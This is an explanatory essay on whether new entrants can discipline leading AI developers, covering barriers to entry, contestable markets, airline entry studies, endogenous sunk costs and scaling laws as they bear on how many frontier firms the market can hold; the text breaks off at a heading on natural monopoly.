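# Can new entrants still discipline leading AI developers when building AI takes vast capital?

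## What does it mean for entry to discipline a powerful firm?

A firm enters a market when it first starts selling there, and the firms already selling there are the incumbents. Entry, or the prospect of it, disciplines an incumbent when it stops that firm from raising prices, cutting quality or slowing improvement at its customers' expense. Many economists and lawyers treat entry as the normal cure for market power. They reason that if a large firm overcharges, its profit will attract new firms, which will push the price back down. Easterbrook (1981) therefore expected lasting monopoly power to be rare, and thought that rival firms would correct a monopoly faster than the courts could.

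Technology companies now make the same argument about AI. In *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*, Jones (2026) argues on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, that prices are falling sharply, rivals keep overtaking the market leaders, and start-ups win most of the new revenue from applications.

A defence that rests on newcomers looks weak in an industry that few of them can afford to join. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own AI, the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) has grown about 3.5 times each year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November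 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). How weak the defence is depends on what a newcomer has to pay for and who else could take the leaders' customers.

### How the industry makes and sells AI

A typical AI product depends on four kinds of company. Chip companies supply the processors. According to an estimate in *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, from the OECD, a research and policy body of mostly rich countries, Nvidia designs over 80% of the graphics chips used for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing capacity, known as compute. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute to build and run models. Application firms turn the models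 into products, such as coding assistants, and sell them to users.

Competition can be strong at one of these layers and weak at the next. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, describes the use of frontier models as fragmented across developers, while three cloud companies hold 63% of the layer beneath. Some companies also operate at several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, rents out cloud capacity, builds models and puts them into its own products, so a new developer may rent compute from a company whose models it hopes to beat.

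A developer trains a model by running an enormous quantity of text through a program with billions of numbers, called parameters, and adjusting those numbers until the program predicts the text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This process uses thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a file of parameters. To answer a customer, the developer loads the file onto chips and computes a reply, which is called inference.

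Business customers usually pay a rate per million tokens, with a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. At a hypothetical flat rate of $5 per million, a request and reply totalling 2,000 tokens would cost one cent. Some developers publish the model's parameter file. Anyone with enough chips can then run such an open-weight model, and any cloud company can sell tokens from it, subject to the licence.

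### Costs, prices and markups

If a company spends $1 billion training a model, that cost is fixed because it is the same whether the model answers one request or a trillion. It is also sunk because the company cannot get the money back if it leaves the business. Some fixed costs are only partly sunk. For example, a firm that owns chips can sell them second-hand. Long contracts for compute are harder to escape. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found $630 billion of such contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, and the company cannot cancel 70% of them by value, whether or not it uses the capacity.

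Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, here one more reply. Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, notes that for a finished model this is nearly all compute and electricity. Because the fixed cost is huge and the marginal cost is small, average cost falls as output rises, an effect called economies of scale. The $1 billion training bill adds $10 to the cost of every million tokens if it is spread over 100 trillion tokens, but only ten cents if it is spread over 10,000 trillion. A newcomer with few customers therefore starts with a higher average cost than an established firm with many.

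The markup is price divided by marginal cost, so a developer that charges $5 for tokens that cost it $2 to produce has a markup of 2.5. Outsiders can rarely observe a developer's markup. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.08 times its spending on compute, but that ratio is not its markup because, as the investment research firm Sacra points out, the spending covers more than answering customers' requests. A markup above 1 does not prove abuse, since a developer that priced at marginal cost would never earn back what it spent on training.

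### Is a large training bill a barrier to entry?

Economists have disagreed for decades about what counts as a barrier to entry, including whether a large capital requirement, such as the cost of training an AI model, is one. In 1956 Joe Bain defined a barrier as an advantage of established sellers, reflected in how far they can keep prices above the competitive level without drawing in new firms. He counted economies of scale and large capital requirements among the causes. In 1968 George Stigler instead defined a barrier as a cost that entrants must bear and incumbents do not. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the confusion this disagreement caused in American courts. In 1984 one court followed Bain and treated large capital requirements as an important barrier in a case against the telephone company AT&T. Two years later another court used Stigler's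 definition and found no barriers in insurance.

The cost of training is therefore a barrier to entry by Bain's definition if it lets the leading developers overcharge without attracting new competitors, but not by Stigler's if those developers had to pay it too.

Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, uses a small model to show how sunk costs can deter entry. Customers buy a quantity 1 − P at price P, an extra unit costs nothing to produce, and the only expense is a sum F that a firm must sink to enter. A monopolist charges 1/2 and earns 1/4. If one rival enters and each firm chooses its output given the other's, the price drops to 1/3 and each earns 1/9. The rival can anticipate this, so it stays out whenever F is above 1/9, which is 44% of the monopolist's earnings. In general, N entrants can each make a profit only if F is below 1/(N+2)².

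That condition does not depend on what the incumbent paid. If F is 0.12 for every firm, including the incumbent, there is no barrier under Stigler's definition, but no rival enters and the monopoly price lasts forever. If the incumbent paid 0.01 and entrants must pay 0.03, there is a barrier under his definition, but three rivals enter and the price falls to 1/5. Bain asked the right question for judging whether entry disciplines a firm.

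In the model, what matters is how large F is relative to the market. A growing market therefore has room for more firms, unless firms respond by spending more on quality, which makes sunk costs grow along with sales. Economists call such costs endogenous.

McAfee and Mialon give scale less weight than Bain did. They argue that an incumbent may cut its output once a newcomer arrives, so scale keeps firms out only where customers are slow to switch. But the incumbent in Schmalensee's model does cut its output, from 1/2 to 1/3, and an entry cost above 1/9 still keeps the rival out. McAfee and Mialon's point about uncertainty matters more for AI. If a firm cannot recover the money it spends on entry and expects to know more next year, it is better off waiting. AI has plenty of this uncertainty. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, treats two questions as unsettled, namely how interchangeable models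 will become and how much money a competitive one will take. He builds four futures from those questions, and the leading developers earn the profits that their valuations assume in only one of them.

Even on Stigler's terms, the leaders may have an advantage, though it comes more from when they bought their chips than from the cost of training. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) considers an incumbent that has already paid for its chips. For as long as those chips last, the incumbent can price tokens above its own marginal cost but below the full cost of an entrant that must buy new chips, so that it makes money while the entrant loses money. A shortage that raises the price of new chips widens the gap between their costs.

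Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, would drop the word "barrier" from such disputes. Both definitions concern the long run, which may be too far off to help customers. Carlton would rather ask how much of a 10% price rise entry would undo in two years, or in five, because evidence can answer that question.

### Four sources of pressure

People who say that competition disciplines AI companies may have any of four things in mind.

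Entry can mean the arrival of a new firm, which need not be small or young. By October 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released Muse Wonder, its first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Patience (2026) observes in *Patience on AI* that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell the model through. A model that business customers cannot easily buy gives them little leverage over other developers.

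The threat of entry may also restrain an incumbent even if no rival ever enters. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes a version of this effect in a model of AI providers and the firms that buy from them. A potential provider enters once the going fee would cover its inference and data collection costs, so the incumbent has a reason to keep its fee below that level. The threat alone is enough in a contestable market, which firms can enter and leave without loss, but an AI developer that leaves loses the money it sank into training.

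Existing firms can discipline each other without new entry. In the same model, a customer with several providers to choose from can switch between them or give up AI, and if switching is easy, the providers undercut each other until none of them gains anything from serving clients. But if each provider is short of computing capacity, a rival may be unable to take on a customer who wants to leave. And if the existing firms merged or left the market, outsiders would have to replace them to keep this competition going.

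The last pressure comes from followers, developers whose best models trail the frontier by some months and cost less to use. If a follower's model does a job for $1, and the leader's does it well enough to save the customer another $3 of staff time, the leader can charge at most $4. If the follower improves and that saving shrinks to $1, the leader can charge at most $2, even if no customer has switched. Patience makes this argument about open-weight models, which can set the price without winning market share.

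Jones's three facts look different once we separate these pressures. When rivals overtake the leaders, that is competition among incumbents or, at most, firms that were already close behind. Start-ups winning revenue in applications are entrants, but in a different layer, where nobody has to train a frontier model. Falling prices could come from any of the four pressures, or from falling costs. Expensive development most weakens new entry and the threat of it. Established rivals can keep competing for as long as investors fund them. Followers can avoid part of the cost by aiming lower, and according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a determined state can always build last year's model.

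### What would count as evidence

The number of entrants is, on its own, a poor guide to whether entry disciplines the leading firms. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only 8 of the 47 had a model that offered the best quality at its price. Developers whose models fall far short of those 8 may do nothing to restrain the leaders. An absence of entrants is also ambiguous, because firms stay out of markets they cannot afford to enter and of markets where prices are already too low to make entry worthwhile.

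Frequent changes in which developer leads are better evidence of pressure, because a leader that could be overtaken within months can't neglect its product for long. But if the lead only moves among the same three or four companies, that is evidence of rivalry among them and doesn't show whether anyone else could replace them. If a single developer stayed ahead for years and its lead widened, that would be strong evidence against discipline.

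Prices have to be compared with costs. An 80% fall in the price of a token is weak evidence of competition if the cost of producing it fell by 90%, since the ratio of price to cost has doubled. The price of a token can also be the wrong measure. The OECD warns that AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens per task, so a customer's cost for each task can rise while the price of a token falls.

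Margins are better evidence of discipline, provided we know why they changed. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, but the company attributed most of the decline to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, Sacra reports, so the fall is weak evidence of competitive pressure. High markups on tokens are compatible with discipline if developers spend the money on training the next model and keep little as profit, but not if large profits persist after training costs.

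Competitive pressure also shows in conduct, since a developer under pressure cuts its price or improves its product soon after a rival does. A developer that can raise prices or quietly serve a worse model without losing customers is not under pressure. Long contracts can delay that pressure. Carlton asks how much longer a market takes to adjust when an incumbent ties up its distributors for five years, with a fifth of the contracts expiring each year, than when it ties them up for three. If a leading AI developer signed up its business customers on the same five-year terms, a rival with a better model could bid for only a fifth of them in its first year, and by the end of that year its model might no longer be the better one.

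## When can the mere threat of entry hold prices down?

In Schmalensee's model, the price falls only when rivals enter. The theory of contestable markets, developed by William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig, implies that under the right conditions even a single seller with no rival in sight would charge no more than its costs. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, concludes that where entry costs are negligible, high concentration and a long absence of entry may be "signs of virtue, not of vice". If AI were such a market, customers would have little to fear from having only a few developers, or even one.

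### Hit-and-run entry

Baumol sets demanding conditions for the threat of entry to hold prices down. A newcomer must be able to produce as cheaply as the incumbent and offer something customers consider equally good. It must be able to leave and recover what it spent on entering, apart from normal wear. It must also be able to judge its prospects by the incumbent's current prices, which requires making its sales before those prices change. Under these conditions, any profit invites a rival to undercut the incumbent, collect the profit for a while and leave when the incumbent responds. Economists call this hit-and-run entry, and the incumbent can prevent it only by setting prices that leave no profit.

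An imaginary AI developer has a fixed cost of $10 billion a year and a marginal cost of $1 per million tokens. It sells 10 billion of these million-token units a year. Its total cost is $20 billion, so it breaks even at $2 a unit. If it charges $2.50, its profit is $5 billion a year.

A newcomer with the same costs charges $2.40 and takes all the customers. Suppose it can recover the unused part of its fixed cost when it leaves, as a firm that rented everything by the month could. After three months it has taken in $6 billion and spent $5 billion, half on fixed costs and half on marginal costs. If the incumbent now cuts its price, the newcomer leaves with a $1 billion profit. The incumbent can remove the incentive to do this only by charging $2, the average cost. A contestable market with these costs would also have just one seller, because a second would spend another $10 billion on fixed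 costs without increasing total output.

Now suppose the $10 billion buys a training run for a model that will sell for a year and has no resale value. The newcomer can still take the customers at $2.40. But the incumbent's own $10 billion is gone whatever it does, so it would rather sell at any price above $1 than lose its customers. If it cuts its price to $1 after three months, the newcomer will have earned $3.5 billion above its marginal costs, $6.5 billion less than it spent on training. A newcomer that expects this stays out, and the price remains at $2.50. Real developers fall between the two cases because their fixed costs are only partly sunk.

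### How small a sunk cost is enough?

In *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* (1987), the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that almost any sunk cost can deter entry. He supposes that once a rival enters, the two firms undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost. The entrant then earns nothing to cover its sunk cost, however small, so it would stay out even if the $10 billion in the example were $10 million. The incumbent can therefore charge the full monopoly price despite the threat of entry.

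The threat of entry weakens as a newcomer expects fiercer competition from the incumbent. Where firms compete more gently, as in Schmalensee's model, a small entry cost does not keep a rival out. Stiglitz shows that a legal minimum price could help customers. If entry requires a sunk cost of $10 million, a price floor a little above $1.002 would let two firms each recover that cost, and both would enter. He doubts that governments could often tell when to use such a rule.

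The threat of entry can also cause waste. In another of Stiglitz's models, a plant wears out after a set number of years, and a rival could enter shortly before that date and take over the market. The incumbent prevents this by building its replacement plant early and leaving it idle. Customers still pay the monopoly price, and the incumbent has spent part of its profit on a plant nobody needs yet. By contrast, an AI developer that trained its next model early to deter entry would have a better model to sell.

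Defenders of contestability reply that an incumbent can't always cut its price at once. In the example with a $10 billion sunk cost, a newcomer that undercuts the incumbent for L years before the incumbent reacts breaks even if the incumbent's original price is about 1 + 1/L dollars. If the incumbent takes a year to react, it can charge no more than the contestable price of $2 without attracting entry. If it takes three months, it can charge up to $5, assuming customers would buy as much at that price. Stiglitz answers that firms usually change prices faster than they change production, and that airlines cut fares very quickly when a rival arrives. An AI developer can change its price list in a day, while a newcomer needs weeks or months to train a model.

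The other reply is that contestability is a matter of degree. Baumol describes the perfectly contestable market as a benchmark that real markets rarely, if ever, meet, and guesses that there are "no sharp discontinuities" as a market moves away from it. His guess concerns the number of firms in a market, but his defenders need prices to change gradually too. In Stiglitz's model, prices jump from average cost to the monopoly level as soon as there is any sunk cost.

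Lower entry costs do reduce prices where competition after entry is milder. In Schmalensee's model, the price falls in steps as the entry cost falls, but only because more rivals enter. A modest sunk cost can still allow firms to enter, yet make the mere threat of entry fail to hold prices down.

### Would the incumbent really fight?

A newcomer stays out only if it believes the incumbent would respond aggressively. Earlier economists assumed that the newcomer expects the incumbent to keep its output unchanged, although the incumbent might do better by cutting output once a rival had arrived. Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, asks when this expectation is justified. In his model, the incumbent can buy capacity before the newcomer decides whether to enter, and it cannot undo the purchase.

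Suppose customers buy 1 − P at price P, as in Schmalensee's example, and each unit of output needs capacity costing 0.20 and nothing else. If both firms buy capacity only after entry, each produces 0.27, the price is 0.47 and the newcomer earns 0.07 before its entry cost. Now suppose the incumbent buys capacity of 0.40 in advance, the amount a monopolist would choose anyway. Because that capacity is already paid for, the incumbent does best to use all of it even after a rival enters. The newcomer's best response is to produce 0.20, which makes the price 0.40 and leaves the newcomer only 0.04 before its entry cost. If entry costs 0.05, the early purchase keeps the newcomer out and preserves the monopoly price of 0.60, at no extra cost to the incumbent.

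Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to deter entrants. Dixit objected that a threat to use it may not be credible, because the incumbent might still be better off leaving it idle after entry. Stiglitz accepts this where firms compete by choosing output, but argues that idle capacity can deter entry where they compete on price. Allen, Deneckere and Faith (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, also find cases in which the incumbent holds idle capacity.

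The compute contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel resemble the capacity in Dixit's model, since they make it cheaper to fight a newcomer on price. The resemblance is limited because a developer can also use the chips for research. Using them to sell cheap tokens in a price war therefore slows work on its next model, and a developer already short of compute has little to spare for a price war.

Commitment can also favour the newcomer. If the incumbent could avoid much of its fixed cost by closing, a newcomer may commit to so much capacity that the incumbent is better off leaving. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (Ramey, 1996) finds that the newcomer's advantage grows as more of the fixed cost becomes avoidable. The incumbent may then have to keep the newcomer out by holding less capacity.

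### What airlines did when Southwest came close

Airlines became the standard example of a contestable market because an airline that gives up a route can fly the plane somewhere else. In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2008) separated the threat of entry from entry itself by following Southwest, a low-fare American airline, as it expanded. The chance that Southwest would start flying a route in the next quarter was about 0.25% when it served only one of the route's two airports and 18.5% when it served both. The threat to a route therefore rose abruptly when Southwest opened at the second airport, often well before it flew the route.

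The study used a 10% sample of American domestic tickets from 1993 to 2004 to examine 704 routes that Southwest threatened, 533 of which it had entered by the end of the period. It compared seven major airlines' fares with each airline's own fares on the same route two to three years before the threat began. By the quarter in which Southwest opened at the second of a route's two airports, fares were 17% lower. They were 29% lower after Southwest began flying the route, so more than half of the fall came before then. Falling costs at those airports do not seem to explain the early drop, which was still 15% after adjusting for the same airlines' fares on other routes from those airports.

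The threat of entry clearly mattered, but these markets were not perfectly contestable. If they had been, the threat alone would have produced the whole fall in fares before Southwest's first flight.

It is also unclear whether the airlines made the early cuts to keep Southwest out or to build loyalty among their passengers before it came. To find out, Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 223 routes that Southwest began flying as soon as it opened at the second airport. Because Southwest had announced these flights in advance, incumbents had little hope of preventing them. Fares on these routes did not fall significantly before entry, which suggests that the early cuts on other routes were meant to deter Southwest, but the data were too limited to show a reliable difference between the two groups.

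*Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (Lawford, 2025) later found a weaker fare response, using a similar design on 78 routes in data from 1999 to 2022. Fares fell 6–8% in the two quarters after the threat began and 16–18% after entry. Only the post-entry falls remained statistically significant when Lawford allowed for errors that persist over time for the same airline and route. Incumbents responded more with seats, offering 30% more when the threat began and 43% more at entry than two to three years before the threat. This looks like an attempt to deter entry by adding capacity, but Lawford included only routes that Southwest went on to enter, so the sample leaves out any route where the extra seats kept Southwest out.

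Other studies in Lawford's literature review also find that actual entry lowers fares more than the threat of entry. Tan (2016) found no fare cuts in the year before Southwest entered a route and cuts of 10–16% afterwards. Gayle and Wu (2013) estimated that one more airline flying a route lowers the typical fare by 4.5%, while one more potential entrant lowers it by 1%.

Airlines are close to the best case for the theory, since they can move their planes, their most expensive asset, to another market. An AI developer can't do the same with a training run it has paid for, so the threat of entry should restrain its rivals less. Southwest was a serious threat to other airlines on a route because it had already paid for much of what it needed at both ends. The nearest equivalent in AI is Meta, which has a frontier model but no corporate sales force.

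### Competition to replace the leader

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms compete mainly by developing new products and methods, and that price competition matters less. Hovenkamp (2008) describes this as a process in which innovation keeps destroying established firms' assets and fortunes but produces much faster growth than a more stable economy would. A leader may charge a monopoly price for as long as it leads, but it has to keep improving because a rival with a better product can take the whole market. This account fits AI better than hit-and-run entry does, since a challenger would normally arrive with a different model rather than a copy of the leader's. The pressure to improve exists only if someone other than the leader has both a reason to innovate and the money to do it.

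*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as how much more a firm would earn if it invested in research than if it did not. Economists have disagreed about which firms have more to gain.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an outsider has a stronger incentive to innovate than a monopolist. Suppose the leader earns $5 billion a year from its current model, and a better model would make the old one worthless and earn its owner $8 billion a year. The leader would gain $3 billion a year by developing it, while an outsider would gain $8 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect, because most of what the leader won would replace profits it already had. An article from the Minneapolis Fed quotes Arrow's conclusion that a monopoly that exists before an invention is "a strong disincentive to further innovation". The argument depends on the monopoly being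 secure. Shapiro explains in *Competition and Innovation* that Arrow compares a monopolist that would keep its old profits if it did nothing with a competitive firm that would take over the market.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982 and assumed instead that a rival will make the improvement if the leader does not. Suppose the better model would not make the old one worthless. If the rival owned the better model, the two firms would compete, and the rival would earn $4 billion a year and the leader $1 billion. If the leader owned both models, it would earn $8 billion. Winning is therefore worth $7 billion a year to the leader and only $4 billion to the rival, so the leader is willing to spend more. Salant points out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"* that this is true even if the leader is worse at research.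 The result holds whenever one firm with both products would earn more than two competing firms earn together.

It also depends on the higher spender being sure to win the race. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty about when a firm will succeed can reverse the result. If the new model would make the old one worthless, winning is worth $8 billion a year to either firm. But the leader earns $5 billion a year until someone succeeds, and spending more to succeed earlier would end that income sooner. The outsider has no such income to lose, so it spends more.

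The threat of entry also depends on how much past research helps with the next discovery. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that if past research does not help at all, no firm can pull ahead, and all of them compete hard until one succeeds. If the outcome is certain, even a tiny lead can discourage a rival. Training a larger model by a known method is closer to a race decided by money, which favours rich incumbents. Searching for a new method is more uncertain, which gives outsiders a better chance.

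Frequent replacement can also discourage the next challenger. Stiglitz notes that a newcomer that expects to be displaced will enter only if its short lead earns enough to cover its sunk costs. If leading is worth $8 billion a year and a lead lasts six months, nobody should spend more than $4 billion to gain one. Investors who put more than that into a training run must expect the model to keep earning after a rival passes it, or one of the leads to last.

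## Do rising development costs leave room for only a few firms?

In most of the examples so far, a newcomer cannot change its entry cost. An AI developer largely chooses its own entry cost, because the cost of training depends on how good a model it wants to build. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), showed that such endogenous sunk costs can grow as fast as the market, so that a larger market no longer makes room for more firms. Sutton tested the idea on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where firms often spend on advertising rather than research.

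### When technology fixes the cost

Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out the simplest version. Customers spend a total of S a year whatever the price. Each of N identical firms chooses its output, as in Schmalensee's model, and the price settles at N/(N−1) times marginal cost. Each firm has revenue of S/N and keeps 1/N of that after marginal costs, so it earns S/N² before it pays its sunk cost, F.

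Firms enter until each one's operating profit only just covers its annual development cost, F, so a market with annual sales of S holds N = √(S/F) firms. If F is $10 billion, a $90 billion market holds three firms and a $1,000 billion market holds ten. That growth lowers the markup from 1.5 to 1.11. But if F rose to $100 billion while the market grew, the market would still hold only three firms, and the markup would stay at 1.5.

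### When firms choose how much to sink

Suppose instead that each firm chooses its product's quality, u, before competing for customers. Customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar, so a model twice as good can sell for twice the price. The sunk cost of reaching quality u is k × u^γ, where k is a constant and γ determines how steeply the cost rises with quality. If γ is 3, a model twice as good costs eight times as much to develop.

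Start with what a firm gains from a better product. A firm with a share s of the market's revenue earns S × s² before sunk costs. If its rivals all offer the same quality and it offers u times as much, its share is

s = 1 − 1/(u + 1/(N−1)).

When all firms have equal quality (u = 1), each firm's share is 1/N, as before. With three firms, a 1% improvement in one firm's quality raises its share from 33.3% to about 33.8%. For any number of firms, a 1% improvement raises the firm's profit by 0.01 × 2S(N−1)²/N³.

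The same improvement raises the firm's sunk cost by 1% of γF. Each firm improves its product until the extra cost uses up the extra profit, so

γF = 2S(N−1)²/N³.

Firms also keep entering until profit only just covers the sunk cost, so F = S/N². Putting S/N² in place of F and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

(N−1)²/N = γ/2.

The size of the market, S, has disappeared. (Sutton's full version adds a set-up cost that does not depend on quality, but its effect fades as spending on quality grows.)

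If γ is 3, N is about 3.2, and each firm sinks about 10% of the whole market's revenue. That is $9 billion in a $90 billion market and about $100 billion in a $1,000 billion one. Because the number of firms must be whole, three enter, and each earns more than it sinks by about 1.2% of the market's revenue, or $12 billion a year in the larger market. A fourth firm does not enter because all four would then lose money.

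The constant k has also disappeared. If cheaper chips halved the cost of every level of quality for every firm, the firms would build better AI models and spend as much as before. So in this model, a general fall in development costs makes no room for newcomers. A change in how steeply costs rise with quality would make room, as would a saving that newcomers get and incumbents don't.

A market that never holds more than three firms need not be bad for customers. In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, Ford and Stern (2011) simulated Sutton's model with γ set to 2. With the values they chose, once the market was large enough for firms to compete on quality, the number of firms slowly fell from about 3.2 towards 2.6. The price rose, and the markup climbed from about 1.46 towards 1.62. Quality rose faster than the price, so customers got more for each dollar as the market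 grew.

That benefit lasts only while the firms compete. Customers in this model always spend S, so a firm pays for quality only to take business from its rivals. All three firms would earn more if they agreed to stop paying for quality, and a firm with no rivals would have no reason to improve its product.

The limit on the number of firms also depends on how strongly customers respond to spending. Schmalensee showed this in 1992 with a simpler model, which the handbook chapter *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (2019) reproduces. The price is fixed, and a firm that spends twice as much as another gets 2^e times the other's market share. If e is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as the market grows. If e is above 1, the number never exceeds e/(e−1), which is six when e is 1.2 and three when it is 1.5. The number of AI developers would therefore stay small only if outspending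 a rival wins a more than proportionate share of customers.

Sheldon thinks genetically modified crops may have followed Sutton's pattern. In the 1980s many small start-ups did basic research. In the 1990s a firm needed genes, methods for inserting them into plants and high-quality seed lines all at once. This raised the sunk cost, and large companies bought up the start-ups. Six firms have run over 80% of American trials of these crops since 1998. Sheldon considers this account plausible but did not test it statistically.

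### From scaling laws to a number of firms

The link between spending and quality is unusually well studied in AI. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and compute, a pattern known as a scaling law. If quality rises as compute to the power a, the compute needed for quality u rises as u to the power 1/a, so γ = 1/a. The table shows the number of firms implied by four values of a.

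| a | Quality gain from doubling compute | γ | Firms (N) | Share of market revenue each firm sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41% | 2 | 2.6 | 15% |
| 0.33 | 26% | 3 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 11% | 6.7 | 5.1 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 10 | 6.9 | 2% |

These figures illustrate the theory and are not a forecast. Low returns to compute leave room for more firms, because outspending a rival then gives only a small advantage.

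Measured scaling laws point to the lower half of the table. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) collects estimates from three studies. If developers increase parameters and data together, those estimates put *a* between about 0.10 and 0.18, which leaves room for four to six firms. But quality here means the inverse of the model's prediction error, which customers don't pay for directly. If what they will pay rises with the square of this measure, γ halves and there is room for only three or four firms.

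Researchers disagree about which way that adjustment goes. Hao and Merrill assume that the price customers will pay rises no faster than quality, which would leave room for more firms. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, assume that a model's economic value grows more than proportionately with the compute and data behind it, even though its prediction error falls more and more slowly. That would leave room for fewer firms. Scaling laws cannot settle the disagreement because it depends on how much customers value better models.

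Hao and Merrill model a single developer, so their model cannot show how many firms would survive, but it is relevant to why development costs keep rising. When a dollar buys more compute, the developer maximizes profit by training a larger model on more data, which raises its training budget. They also find that the industry's current spending exceeds the most profitable amount for a lone developer if willingness to pay rises only with the logarithm of quality. The spending makes sense for such a developer if willingness to pay rises nearly in proportion to quality, roughly as quality to the power 0.77, and if neither data nor progress in chips runs out. Sutton's theory suggests another explanation: developers spend more than a monopolist would because they are also trying to take each other's customers. Over-optimistic investors would produce the same pattern.

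### Imitation, unequal costs and different customers

Sutton's equation assumes that every firm pays the same for a given level of quality, chooses its quality once and cannot copy a rival, and that all customers judge quality on the same single scale. None of these assumptions fits AI well.

Imitation may matter most. In the example with γ at 3 and a market of $90 billion, each of three leaders spends $8.9 billion on development and earns $10 billion before subtracting that cost. A follower whose model is 80% as good would earn about $1.2 billion, but developing that model from scratch would cost $4.6 billion, so it stays out. If it could build the model for a tenth of that by using published methods or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), it would enter and make a profit. The leaders' markup would fall only from 1.5 to 1.42, but each would then earn $7.8 billion, less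 than the $8.9 billion it spent. Customers would get lower prices, and the leaders would have a reason to spend less on the next model or to drop out.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, expect following the leading developers to stay cheap indefinitely. Under scaling laws, a slightly worse model needs far less compute. With γ at 6.7, a model 80% as good as the best costs less than a quarter as much to train. Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given quality with less compute, so matching today's best model in six months should cost a fraction of what the leader paid. This is a good argument that followers will restrain prices, but a weaker one that many firms will stay at the frontier, because followers still depend on a leader.

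Unequal costs are less of a threat to customers than they look, at least while some weaker firms survive. The chapter on entry games describes a market with a few strong firms and a fringe of small, identical ones that only just break even. If a strong firm's costs fall, it sells more and some of the fringe leaves. The price does not change, because it must still be just high enough for the remaining small firms to cover their costs. The strong firm keeps the saving as profit. Once its advantage has driven out the whole fringe, nothing in the model holds the price there any longer. (The model also assumes that firms sell identical products and cannot raise their quality.)

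Developers must also decide how much to spend on each new generation of models. In Zhang and Zhang's model, customers care about how a model compares with its rivals, so a developer's model loses value whenever a competitor improves, and even the leader must keep investing to hold its position. They also assume a feedback loop in which better models attract more users, whose feedback improves the models further. If a developer learns from that feedback faster than old data lose their value, a small lead grows until one firm has the whole market, even without predatory pricing. Their simulations show what follows from these assumptions but do not show that the assumptions hold. Goldstein and Salib doubt the feedback loop, arguing that progress now depends less on users' data than on building good virtual environments in which models practise hard tasks and check their own answers.

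Not all customers want the best model. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes a market like the one for cars, in which frontier models are luxury products for a minority of customers, such as those doing new science or high-stakes regulated work, while cheap open-weight models handle routine coding, drafting and search. If so, only revenue from the luxury part of the market would pay for frontier training. Under Sutton's equation, the number of frontier firms would stay the same, but each could afford much lower sunk costs. Developers that had borrowed and built for the whole market would be in trouble.

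He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, reach nearly the opposite result by assuming that a model raises every less-skilled worker to its own level. Suppose the leader's model solves 60% of problems and a rival's solves 55%. A worker who can solve 40% alone gains 20 points from the leader's model and 15 from the rival's. A worker who can solve 10% gains 50 from the leader's and 45 from the rival's. The leader's model adds 5 points more than the rival's for every worker below the rival's level, so the leader can charge for those 5 points and take every customer, even if the rival gives its model away.

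The leader in this model wins the whole market, but a follower limits what it can charge. If workers' skills are spread evenly and inference costs nothing, a leader without a rival would charge the equivalent of 30 points. A follower cuts that price by five-sixths, even if it has no customers. Without customers, however, the follower cannot pay for its own training, so it will exist only if somebody else pays, such as a government or a company that makes its money elsewhere. He and colleagues also find that high-quality training data adds little value at modest levels of capability but becomes a bottleneck at the frontier, which is another reason following is cheaper than leading.

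Quality in AI may also have more than one dimension. In later work (1998), summarised by Sheldon, Sutton found that heavy research spending leads to concentration only if progress along one line of research wins customers from products based on other lines. If the lines are separate and their products are poor substitutes, an industry can spend heavily on research and still have many firms. Today's general-purpose models look like the concentrated case, since one model can write code, check contracts and plan holidays.

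### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

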